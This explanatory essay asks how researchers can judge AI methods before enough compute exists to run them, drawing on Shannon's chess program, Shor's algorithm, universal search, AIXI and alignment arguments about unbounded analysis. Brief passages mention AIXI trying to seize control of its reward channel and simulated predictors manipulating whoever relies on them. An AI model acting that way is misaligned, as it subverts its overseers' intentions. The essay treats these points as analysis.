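# Knowing whether an AI method works before there is enough computing power to test it

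## What would it mean to know that a method works before running it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often propose a method years before anyone can run it at its intended size. A method here is a general recipe that people can run at many sizes, such as an algorithm, a way of training a system, or a scheme for supervising one. The full-size run may require more computing power than exists, or more money than anyone will spend on an untested method. Until that run happens, people deciding whether to back the method must rely on indirect evidence, such as mathematical proofs, small experiments, and trials that substitute something available now for a system that nobody has built. This problem affects both methods meant to make AI systems more capable and methods meant to keep them doing what people want.

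Computer chess is an early and fairly clean case. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that plays perfectly. From the current position, it lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. Every line ends because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backward from the final positions, assuming that each player chooses the outcome best for themselves, until it has labeled each currently available move as won, drawn or lost. It plays a move with the best label.

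Shannon knew without running this program that its labels would be right, because chess has finitely many lines, no chance and no hidden information. He also knew, by equally simple reasoning, that the program was useless. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side opens roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side opens (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines. He wrote that at one line per microsecond, choosing the first move would take over 10⁹⁰ years. The division actually gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. In a 2025 university lecture, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Tsan-sheng Hsu estimated that present-day machines are about 10⁸ times as fast as Shannon assumed, which still leaves more than 10⁹⁸ years.

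No machine beat the world champion until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, and even Deep Blue did not play perfect chess. It ran on 480 custom chips (Feng-hsiung Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*) and examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two (Schaeffer, 2001, *A Gamut of Games*).

Speed explains less of that victory than one might expect. Shannon had also outlined a modest program that looks three moves ahead for each side, assuming it would examine a million positions a second, a speed he called very optimistic. Deep Blue was 200 times faster than that. But looking one more move ahead multiplies the work by 1,000, so the same program running on Deep Blue's hardware, with the same time per move, would not have searched even one full move deeper. The added depth had to come from ideas, and Schaeffer lists several, including searching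 shallowly first and then deeper, storing the results for positions already analysed, reordering the moves, and following some lines further than others. Another idea, alpha-beta pruning, abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. With good ordering of moves, this lets a program look about twice as deep for the same work.

### Four things that "it works" can mean

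Did Shannon have a working chess method in 1950? The answer depends on which of four claims one has in mind.

A method *works in principle* if it would solve the problem given unlimited compute (the amount of calculation a run uses). Exhaustive search, for example, works in principle for chess. A fully specified program of this kind is an *unbounded solution*. Having one is progress because it shows that a machine could solve the problem in principle, which people have sometimes doubted. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess.

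A method *works within a budget* if it does its job with an amount of compute that somebody could actually have. Exhaustive search fails this test, while Shannon's modest program barely passes. It scores the positions three moves ahead with a rough formula, which takes about 10⁹ evaluations. Shannon estimated that this would take more than sixteen minutes a move, or ten hours for the machine's half of a forty-move game. But the program plays purposeful chess rather than perfect chess. Designers often bring a method within budget this way, by asking less of it.

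A further claim is that a method *beats its rivals* given the same computing power, since a method can be feasible to run and still perform badly. Shannon expected his modest program to be a weak player. He cited an experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, in which a chess master chose a move after considering just 44 positions, compared with the program's billion. Shannon therefore proposed a selective program that would follow forcing moves further and ignore most others. He believed it would play "a fairly strong game", but he had not run it.

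The ranking of two methods can also reverse as the compute budget changes. With unlimited compute, no rival can beat the exhaustive chess program. But suppose it searches one branch at a time and someone stops it after a year. At one line per microsecond, it will have covered about 3 × 10¹³ of 10¹²⁰ lines. Almost any rival could then beat it, because it would not have finished searching the first of White's twenty possible opening moves and would have no grounds for preferring any of them.

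Finally, a method *works in use* if the people who rely on its results find them acceptable. Even perfect chess can fall short of this. Shannon's perfect player labels each position only as won, drawn or lost, so for it, in his words, "a smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". It does not favour a quick win over one that takes a hundred moves. In a drawn position, it does not favour moves that set a human opponent a hard problem over moves that lead to an easy draw. A program that makes mistakes might be better for a club player who wants a sparring partner, or for a tournament team that wants to win against fallible opponents.

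AI today has the same gap between test scores and practical value. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evaluation gap" and write that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A proof that a method is correct may not show how much computing power it needs, an estimate of that computing power may not show whether the method beats its rivals, and a method that beats its rivals on a test may still be of little practical use. Evidence against one claim may also leave the others intact. Deep Blue beat the best human player without solving chess, which is still unsolved except for endings with up to seven pieces. A proof that its method could not work in principle would therefore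 have been a poor reason to reject it. When someone announces that a method works, or that it cannot, readers first need to establish which claim the evidence concerns.

### Training in plain words

Most AI methods in use now learn, unlike Shannon's chess programs. Judging these methods in advance requires a few terms that his paper can help explain.

Shannon scored a position by adding up the pieces: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. He subtracted half a point for each instance of certain weaknesses in the pawn formation and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He admitted that these last two figures were rough estimates. He also mentioned that a second program might adjust such numbers based on the results of games, though he thought the schemes proposed so far were impractical.

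A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called *parameters*, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. *Training* is the process of adjusting them. Bengio and colleagues explain that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm changes the strengths to improve its performance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the parameters usually stay fixed once the model is in service.

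The algorithm reduces the model's *loss*, which measures its error on the training objective. A language model's objective, for example, may be to predict the next word in a text. If it gave the actual next word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69, compared with about 2.30 for a probability of one tenth. The model's loss is the average over many words. Training computes which small change in each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this on new text.

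Each repetition uses *compute*, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The number of operations grows with the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. For the largest models, Bengio and colleagues report that the first and biggest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

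Before training starts, the experimenter also has to choose the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not adjust. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. If the rate is too high, the model overshoots and may never settle, and if it is too low, the model has hardly improved by the time the compute runs out.

A single disappointing run is hard to interpret because either the method or its hyperparameters may be at fault. An experimenter can find out which by repeating a small run with dozens of settings, but may get only one attempt at a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Small runs are therefore cheaper and, in this respect, more informative than large ones. Their weakness is that they fall short of the method's *target scale*, the amount of compute or the level of capability at which it has to work. A *small-scale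 test* is a run of the same method far below its target scale, made to learn about the method at that scale.

### Why the test may be unavailable

A method may simply be *too expensive to test today*, but this obstacle can shrink. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that pace holds, a run a thousand times larger than present ones is about five years away. The trend reflects higher spending as well as better chips. Computer chess followed this course. Feng-hsiung Hsu recalls that when he and his colleagues designed Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. The team could find out by building the faster machine, without having to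 deduce the answer beforehand.

Other methods *could not run on any physical computer*, however long the trend continued. The energy of a system limits how many operations it can perform per second. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied this physical law to all the matter in the universe and calculated that it could have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the big bang, with storage for about 10⁹⁰ bits. Shannon's exhaustive search has 10¹²⁰ lines, each of which takes many operations to play out, so a computer made of all that matter would not have finished it by now.

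That verdict applies only to the method, not to perfect chess itself. Shannon also described a dictionary that lists every possible position with the right move beside it. He estimated that there were about 10⁴³ positions and dismissed this design as equally impractical. On Lloyd's figures, however, the dictionary would fit easily into the universe, so the change of method makes perfect chess physically possible. The dictionary would still need far more storage than the 10²¹ bits or so that Lloyd gave as a high estimate for all the computers in existence when he wrote.

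Sometimes the target system does not exist yet. Suppose a chess federation in 1950 had wanted to test a way of catching players who secretly take their moves from a machine stronger than any human. No such machine existed, and no amount of money could have produced one that year. The federation could have had a grandmaster pass moves to a weak player and watched whether the arbiters noticed. The grandmaster would then have been a *stand-in*, something available now that is used in place of a missing system. How much the trial showed would have depended on whether a machine's moves look as suspicious as a grandmaster's, which nobody in 1950 could have checked.

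Researchers are in the federation's position when they design ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than any built so far. Waiting helps them less than it helped the builders of Deep Blue, because they can't test a method until the system it is meant to supervise exists, and by then they may already depend on the result.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can partly substitute for running a method at full size. Researchers can prove a guarantee from stated assumptions, often for every size at once, though the guarantee no longer applies where the assumptions fail. They can analyze what a fully specified program would do with unlimited compute. They can show that a method works on a small problem, as Leonardo Torres y Quevedo did in 1914 with a machine that could always win with king and rook against a lone king, a chess ending simple enough for explicit rules.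 They can train small models of increasing size, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and extend it to sizes nobody has tried. Comparing two methods at a small size suggests which to prefer at a large one. Close measurement of small models may reveal early signs of abilities and failures that become plain only in large models. Researchers can also run trials in which a person, a weaker model or an artificial task stands in for the system they cannot yet study.

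## Can a proof show that a method works?

Shannon showed with one short argument that exhaustive search plays perfect chess, and with another that it would take too long to run. A proof can also show that a method is fast. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor presented a fast way for a quantum computer to factor whole numbers into primes. Several cryptographic systems, including the widely used RSA, relied on the belief that factoring large numbers takes impractically long. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor proved that his method was correct and fast, and noted that nobody knew how to build the computer it required.

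To factor a number n, the method picks a random number x and divides its successive powers by n. Unless x shares a factor with n, the remainders eventually reach 1, first at some power r, and then repeat. If r is even, then x^r − 1, which is a multiple of n, equals (x^(r/2) − 1) × (x^(r/2) + 1). The factors of n are usually split between the two brackets, and in that case the greatest common divisor of n and the first bracket is a factor of n. With n = 33 and x = 5, for example, r is 10, 5⁵ − 1 is 3,124, and the greatest common divisor of 3,124 and 33 is 11. If n is the product of two different odd primes, a random x works at least half the time, and the method can try another after a failure.

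There is no known fast way to find r on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of many values, in one register. Shor's method calculates the remainders within the superposition and then applies a Fourier transform, an operation that brings out repeating patterns. Measuring the register gives a number from which an ordinary computer can often work out r. Shor calculated a lower limit on the chance that a run succeeds, and how many runs are needed to make failure unlikely.

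Shor could prove all this because each part of the problem had an exact description. A correct answer is a number other than 1 and n that divides n, which anyone can check by division. In his model, the state of a machine with 50 two-state parts is a list of 2⁵⁰ numbers, each operation changes one or two of the parts according to a fixed table, and the squared sizes of the numbers give the probabilities of the possible measurements. Shor could therefore count the operations his method needs. Doubling the number of digits in n slightly more than quadruples that count, whereas the running time of the best ordinary method known grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

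Shor's proof did not cover whether anyone could build a quantum computer. He named two main obstacles, interference from the surroundings and imprecise operations, and warned that both get worse as the machine grows, so it might turn out to be feasible to build small quantum computers but not ones large enough to be useful. He also did not prove that his method is faster than every possible ordinary method. He compared it with the fastest one known, and someone may yet find a faster one.

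Quantum methods without such a proof are harder to judge in advance. In Shor's own paper, for example, a register should hold zero at certain points in the calculation, and measuring it then would expose some errors and might remove others. But measurement takes time, so Shor wrote that somebody should check by analysis or experiment whether the benefit justifies the extra time. Some quantum methods are entirely heuristic. Researchers might, for instance, adjust a machine's operations by trial and error until its answers to a scheduling problem improve, with no theorem about how good the answers will get. They can simulate small cases on ordinary computers. But simulating 50 two-state parts requires storing about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each additional part doubles that, so they have to wait for the hardware to test larger cases.

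### Universal search and its constant factor

Theorists have also proved guarantees for methods that cover a far wider range of tasks than factoring. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a universal search for problems whose solutions are quick to check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search as running every possible program in parallel and giving a program that is l bits long a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. For example, a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. The search checks each output as it appears and stops at the first correct one.

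Suppose a program of length l solves the problem in time t, including the time to check its answer. The search gives that program a fraction 2^−l of the running time, so the search finishes within 2^l × t. This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including those nobody has discovered. Anyone can therefore write a factoring program today that is as fast as the best possible one for ordinary computers, apart from a constant factor.

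The constant factor makes the guarantee almost useless in practice. If the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 typed characters, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, far beyond Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe. Theorems of this kind describe how running time grows with the size of the problem, so they leave out any factor that doesn't depend on size. Hutter warns that O(1), the usual notation for an unspecified constant, can stand for a huge number such as 10⁴².

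Hutter devised a universal search that replaces this factor with 5. It applies to any exactly specified problem, even one whose solutions are slow to check. One part goes through all possible mathematical proofs and collects those that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. Another part calculates the time limits for the input at hand. The third part, which gets 80% of the computing time, runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. He proved that the total time is at most 5t + db + c, where t is the proven time limit of any program that has such a proof, b is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d are constants. But c is larger than 2^l, where l is now the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c alone would again require more computation than the universe could supply.

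*The New AI* points out that additive constants are generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but that both can make universal search infeasible. Modified versions have still had some success. Hutter cites applications of Levin search to difficult machine learning problems, and *The New AI* describes a variant that adjusts the programs' time shares and reuses them on new problems. The evidence for these versions comes from running them, because the theorem gives no reason to expect an answer within a reasonable time.

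### AIXI

Hutter also proposed AIXI, an unbounded solution for an agent that must act in an unknown environment. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI in terms of all the environments that a computer program could generate. Each environment gets a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simple environments count for more. As observations arrive, environments that fit them poorly lose weight. For every possible plan, the agent calculates the expected future reward in each environment, with later rewards counting for less, and averages the results by weight. It then takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process.

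No computer can carry out these instructions exactly. Hutter described a limited version that does better than any other agent restricted to time t and length l, but its own computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, which includes the same 2^l factor as Levin's search.

The theorems about AIXI guarantee less than they appear to, even with unlimited computing power. One theorem is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, including one that does nothing. If a rival did at least as well as a given policy everywhere and better somewhere, the two would have to choose different actions in some situation. We can then construct an environment that leads to that situation and gives full reward forever after the first policy's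 action and none after the rival's. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't do at least as well everywhere.

AIXI also provably gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's rewards over all environments, using the same weights. But the weights depend on the programming language used to measure description length. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter enormously for AIXI.

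Their main construction starts from any policy that a computer can follow. They add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates, and they choose a language in which this trap has a very short description. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the policy is to do nothing, and doing nothing earns 0.1 on average. With a suitable language, the agent starts out about 99% certain of the trap. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent keeps doing nothing, even if another action would in fact earn 1. Because it never deviates, it never gets evidence that the trap isn't there. In a task of predicting binary digits, a similar trap can limit AIXI to one correct prediction in three, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI using one language can also score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that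 uses another.

Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, so the objection that they are contrived has not yet been made into a theorem. AIXI does keep one guarantee, that it learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. An agent that explores more can also be guaranteed good average performance in the long run, whatever the language, but it has to take actions that by its own calculations are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap it can't escape, because once inside, it has no better option.

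### Limits on what anyone can prove

In 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved that no computable prediction method is both nearly as general as AIXI, which nobody can run, and simple enough to analyze. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

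Legg first proved that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a fixed constant. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were well below n, the sequence's would be below n too, and the predictor would have to learn it, but it gets every digit wrong. Legg also showed how to construct predictors with the required ability whose complexity is only slightly above n.

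His main theorem applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that can express the claim "this predictor learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n". For each such system there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, no proof in the system establishes this claim for any predictor, even though the claim is true of infinitely many predictors.

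The argument resembles one that Gregory Chaitin used for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Imagine a program that searches all the proofs in the system until it finds one that establishes the claim for some predictor, then prints that predictor. The program needs to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write, or about 20 bits for a million. If the search succeeded, this short program would describe the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be at most a constant plus roughly log₂ n. But as long as the system proves no false claims of this kind, the predictor must have a complexity of about n, by the first result. These cannot both be true for large n, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimated that m is on the order of 1,000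 for reasonable choices of system.

Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is true of predictors meant to learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, but few people need such a predictor. Legg showed that the difficulty comes entirely from sequences that are extraordinarily slow to generate. A single short predictor, though far too slow to use, learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. Proofs about methods for narrower classes of sequences therefore remain possible. To be of practical interest, they would also have to limit the predictor's computing time and establish how quickly it learns, which Legg expected to be much more difficult.

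Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also leaves room for proofs about particular programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as always giving legal chess moves. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for legal chess. Given any program H, they could write a new program that runs H to the end, ignores the result and then gives legal chess moves. The new program would give legal moves only if H finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

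Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as Shannon and Shor did about their methods. Designers can also choose to write programs they know how to reason about. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know". Hutter's search is much like this, since it ignores any program for which it has found no proof.

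### What a proof about a program leaves out

Even when a proof is available, it is about a description of the program and its task. Computer scientists have argued over how much this matters since De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked program verification, the attempt to prove that a program meets a formal specification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, use it and catch its mistakes, and that nobody would do this for a verification, which might run to 20,000 tedious lines for a 300-line program. Supporters hoped to verify small algorithms and then combine the results into verifications of large systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that large systems are full of special cases and improvised repairs, and gave the example of the French National Railroad's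 payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. They also noted that practitioners knew from tests and everyday use that the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm was far better than its predecessor years before anyone proved it.

Their prediction that verification was "bound to fail" has not held up. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) quotes Harry Lewis, who edited a collection of classic papers, as writing that verification techniques are now widely used for hardware designs. Computers also check proofs that few people would want to read line by line. According to Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, OpenAI used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to verify its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 17 hours. He estimates that the same work would take people 132,800 hours. That estimate is rough, since it assumes that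 a research article takes 20 times as much effort per page as a textbook, but the saving would be very large even if the estimate were far too high.

Reducing the work of checking does not answer another of the 1979 objections. People's requirements for a program start out informal, and somebody has to turn them into a formal specification. A formal proof can't show that the specification matches the original requirements, because those requirements are informal.

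In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a similar problem about the machine. An algorithm is a logical structure, he argued, while a program running on a computer is a physical process, so one can prove things about the algorithm but no proof can guarantee how the machine will perform. A letter of protest, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the goal of verification, which was never an absolute guarantee. Leslie Lamport had made much the same complaint about the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), saying that it set sensible engineering against a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification. In a later summary, Fetzer (1990) made it a question of how confident one needs to be in a system, adding, "We cannot know without testing the system." This version of his position is hard to reject, and it fits Shor's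 case. Shor proved what a machine would do if it matched his model, and only building one could show how closely a real machine matches it.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, rejects the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. He points out that if the specification is true of everything, proving that the program meets it takes one step. This refutes the claim in its strongest form, but it also shows that a reader can learn nothing from a valid proof. How much one learns depends on the specification, and writing a specification means deciding what to leave out. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whom Ladkin quotes elsewhere, argued that models "have to ignore things" because they describe the world at some level of abstraction.

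A factoring program has a short specification that nobody disputes, but nobody can write one for many of the tasks that people give to learning systems. Developers train an image classifier on labelled photographs because they can't define a picture of a cat mathematically, and they train a chatbot on examples and ratings because they can't define a helpful answer. Hutter acknowledges that his theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

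Researchers can still prove some things about learned systems. They can sometimes prove that no change of brightness below a certain size will alter a classifier's label for a particular photograph, though this doesn't show that the label is correct. They can also prove that a classifier chosen from a limited range of candidates will probably make few errors on new examples if it makes few errors on enough random examples from the same source. That guarantee no longer holds when users submit a different kind of picture. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker supports formal verification but says that many papers substantially over-claim for it. A proof about a way of supervising AI, such as having two systems debate before a human judge, also depends on a mathematical model of the judge, and researchers have to observe real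 judges to find out whether the model fits them.

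## Does solving a problem with unlimited computing power bring a real solution closer?

Some researchers deliberately look for programs like AIXI and Shannon's exhaustive search, even though nobody will ever run the first or see the second finish. This is part of *unbounded analysis*, which means working out how a program would behave on a computer with no limit on speed or memory. The usual defence of it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

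Yudkowsky argues that any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so someone who can't solve the problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less. He adds that if more speed and memory would not help, the person must lack an understanding of the work the program has to do. He concludes that researchers should clear up this confusion first, in the simplest setting where it still arises, because the tricks that make a program fast would only get in the way.

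His example of the confusion is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, about a touring chess automaton. Poe correctly believed that the automaton hid a human player, but he also argued that no pure machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, so a mechanism can be arranged to follow the same steps. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the one before, and the opponent's "indeterminate will" would interrupt whatever the machine was doing.

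Poe had noticed that the number of ways a chess game can continue keeps growing, which is why chess takes so much computation. But he wrongly thought that a machine could play only if the course of the game were known in advance. It only needs a rule for answering each move the opponent might make. A machine a million times faster would not have helped Poe, because he had no instructions to give it. Deep Blue's design might not have helped him much either, because its many shortcuts would have obscured the simple idea underneath.

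Shannon had several things that Poe lacked. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had worked out what a machine can compute. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theory of games, which implies that every chess position is won, drawn or lost. Engineers were building computers that could follow any program. Shannon describes an instruction that compares two stored numbers and selects the next step in the program based on which is larger. A machine with that instruction can respond to an opponent whose moves it can't predict.

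These advantages made the idea easier to find, but Poe's contemporary Charles Babbage, whose calculating machine Poe had contrasted with the chess player, found much of it without them. According to Pizelo's *Games Built the Computer*, Babbage had already described the tree of possible moves in noughts and crosses in an unpublished essay of 1821–22. The notation was unwieldy, Babbage did not work out the best strategy, and an editor told him that no reader would understand the manuscript. In 1864 The Spectator reported his claim that automata could, in principle at least, play all games of skill. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 133 years later. Babbage's case supports Yudkowsky's view that Poe's obstacle was conceptual, but it also shows that a working machine can still be a long way off after someone overcomes that obstacle.

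### Working without running the program

Yudkowsky admits that unbounded analysis has pitfalls, one of which is that mistakes can survive when nobody can run the code. Shannon's paper contains a mild example, though in a part about practical programs. He expected the selective one of his two designs to be stronger, without having run either. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers shared this preference until the 1970s, when faster hardware and more efficient search gave the advantage to programs that consider every move. Shannon's argument that exhaustive search plays perfectly needed no such correction, because it did not depend on how well a rough scoring formula would perform.

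Researchers can also simplify a problem so much that they remove the hard part. Suppose they want to understand how an AI system could build a successor that keeps the system's goals and is at least as capable as the system itself. With unlimited computing power, it might seem that the system could simulate a successor exactly and build it if the results are good. But a system has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this method would only work for successors smaller than their maker, and it doesn't help researchers understand the successors they were asking about.

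Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn the omission into a new requirement. Here, the system must be able to approve a successor by reasoning about its design, without knowing exactly what it will do. Researchers then studied systems that search for logical proofs about their successors, with no limit on the length of the search. This version was still very unrealistic, but nobody knew how to solve it, so it had kept at least one difficult part of the original problem. It might also have introduced a new difficulty that would disappear for systems that reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this possibility should show how probabilities solve the problem.

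A third mistake is to hide the confusion in a term that nobody has said how to calculate. AIXI calculates as if its own workings were outside the world, connected to it only by observations and actions, so it can't represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head. A researcher might try to fix this by adding a term for the expected value of every action that damages or alters the agent's hardware. But without a method for calculating that term, the formula can't be turned into a program, even for an unlimited computer.

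Asking "Can I write the code yet?" exposes this last mistake. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who believes that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves, using random numbers for goodness in the meantime. When the programmer reaches the part that calculates goodness, there is nothing to write. The programmer didn't need to run the program to discover this, so the display was wasted effort. Trying to write the central instructions on a whiteboard would have revealed the gap sooner.

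The test provides only part of what running the program would. It detects missing instructions, but a complete set of instructions may still do something its author doesn't expect. AIXI passes the test, but Leike and Hutter did not show until 2015 that one of its best-known guarantees also holds for an agent that does nothing. A complete specification does make such criticism possible, because nobody can dismiss the criticism by changing what the definition means. For example, people were able to point out that AIXI, as defined, would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards.

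### Treating computing power as free

A related argument assumes unlimited resources in order to decide which problems deserve attention. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares this to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car can ignore fuel stations until late in the planning, because they are everywhere. For an electric car, charging points may be scarce enough to determine the route. Planners should therefore start with whatever is scarce. Since computing power and data are both growing quickly, AI researchers can leave them until later.

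With unlimited data and computing power, people already know roughly how to make the best possible predictions. One way is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. So johnswentworth proposes assuming perfect prediction and asking what would still go wrong. For example, an employer might want to hire good workers and have records of how managers rated past employees. Unlimited records and computing power would let the employer predict those ratings as well as possible. But if managers favour people who flatter them, the system will select flatterers, and better prediction will make it select them more reliably. The hard part is turning what the employer wants into something to predict and then collecting the right data. According to johnswentworth, working data scientists also find this to be the hard part.

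Commenters on the post disagreed about what the assumption achieves. Donald Hobson thought it was more useful for showing which parts of a problem people can solve without first solving the rest than for showing which parts are hard. John Maxwell pointed out that unlimited computing power can also create problems. Some of the programs that Solomonoff induction considers, for example, might simulate intelligent beings who manipulate the predictions to influence whoever relies on them. Since nobody expects to use Solomonoff induction, Maxwell wanted to know whether this failure would affect any method at sufficient scale or only this one.

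In reply, johnswentworth described the approach as problem relaxation: removing a constraint, solving the easier problem and using the answer to guide work on the original. A solution may use unlimited computing power but doesn't have to, so every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, and the relaxed problem can never be harder. If one method with unlimited computing power fails but another avoids the failure, the problem is easy after all. It is a good candidate for a hard problem only if no known method would solve it.

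This answers Maxwell, but it makes the procedure more demanding than the original post suggests, because researchers who find a failure of perfect prediction must also look for other methods that avoid it. Even then, the result depends partly on their own ability to find such methods. Poe, for example, had found a good candidate for a hard problem by this standard, but the solution turned out to fit in a paragraph.

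Assuming unlimited computing power can also make a problem look too easy. Chess becomes trivial with unlimited computing power, but much of the work that led to Deep Blue went into using limited computing power well. The assumption is reasonable when a few years of growth in computing power would supply what a method needs, but misleading when the need grows as steeply as it does in chess.

### Whether practical methods come from unbounded ones

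Critics can object that a practical solution may have a quite different structure from one that assumes unlimited computing power. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did not begin with a perfect predictor that engineers then adapted to run on real computers. Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network loosely modelled on nerve cells, in 1958, six years before Ray Solomonoff published his full theory of ideal prediction. Later researchers improved neural networks largely by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked.

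This history is compatible with Yudkowsky's first premise. Anyone who can train a useful network on a real computer could also train it on an imaginary one with unlimited power, and so has an unbounded solution too. But the premise doesn't determine which solution researchers should look for first, and the developers of deep learning got results without waiting for a theory of ideal learning.

Hobson's comment suggests one reply, since he expects efficient and comprehensible algorithms to approach some simple ideal as their resources grow, and thinks the ideal is often easier to find. For example, he says brute-force search is simpler than backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to change each parameter during training. For a network with 1,000 parameters and ten permitted values for each, brute-force search would try all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations and keep the one with the lowest loss.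 Ordinary training is also meant to minimize the loss, but it does so in small steps. So one can describe deep learning as an approximation to an unbounded solution, even though nobody derived it from one. The description fits chess even better, because alpha-beta pruning finds a move exactly as good as a full search to the same depth.

For neural networks, however, the brute-force description leaves out an important effect of training. A large network usually has many settings that fit its training examples equally well, and some of these perform badly on new examples. Brute-force search gives no reason to choose one over another, but ordinary training tends to find settings that also work on new examples, for reasons researchers only partly understand. A theorist who had studied only the brute-force version would not have predicted this.

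The better reply is that unbounded analysis can be useful even if practical methods look nothing like the ideal. The employer's system would select flatterers whether it made its predictions with a neural network or with a technique nobody has invented yet. Unbounded analysis can identify such a fault years before anyone builds the system. It is much less reliable as a source of designs, because the ideas that reduce the computing power a method needs may also be the ones that make it work.

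### Evolution as a run that has already happened

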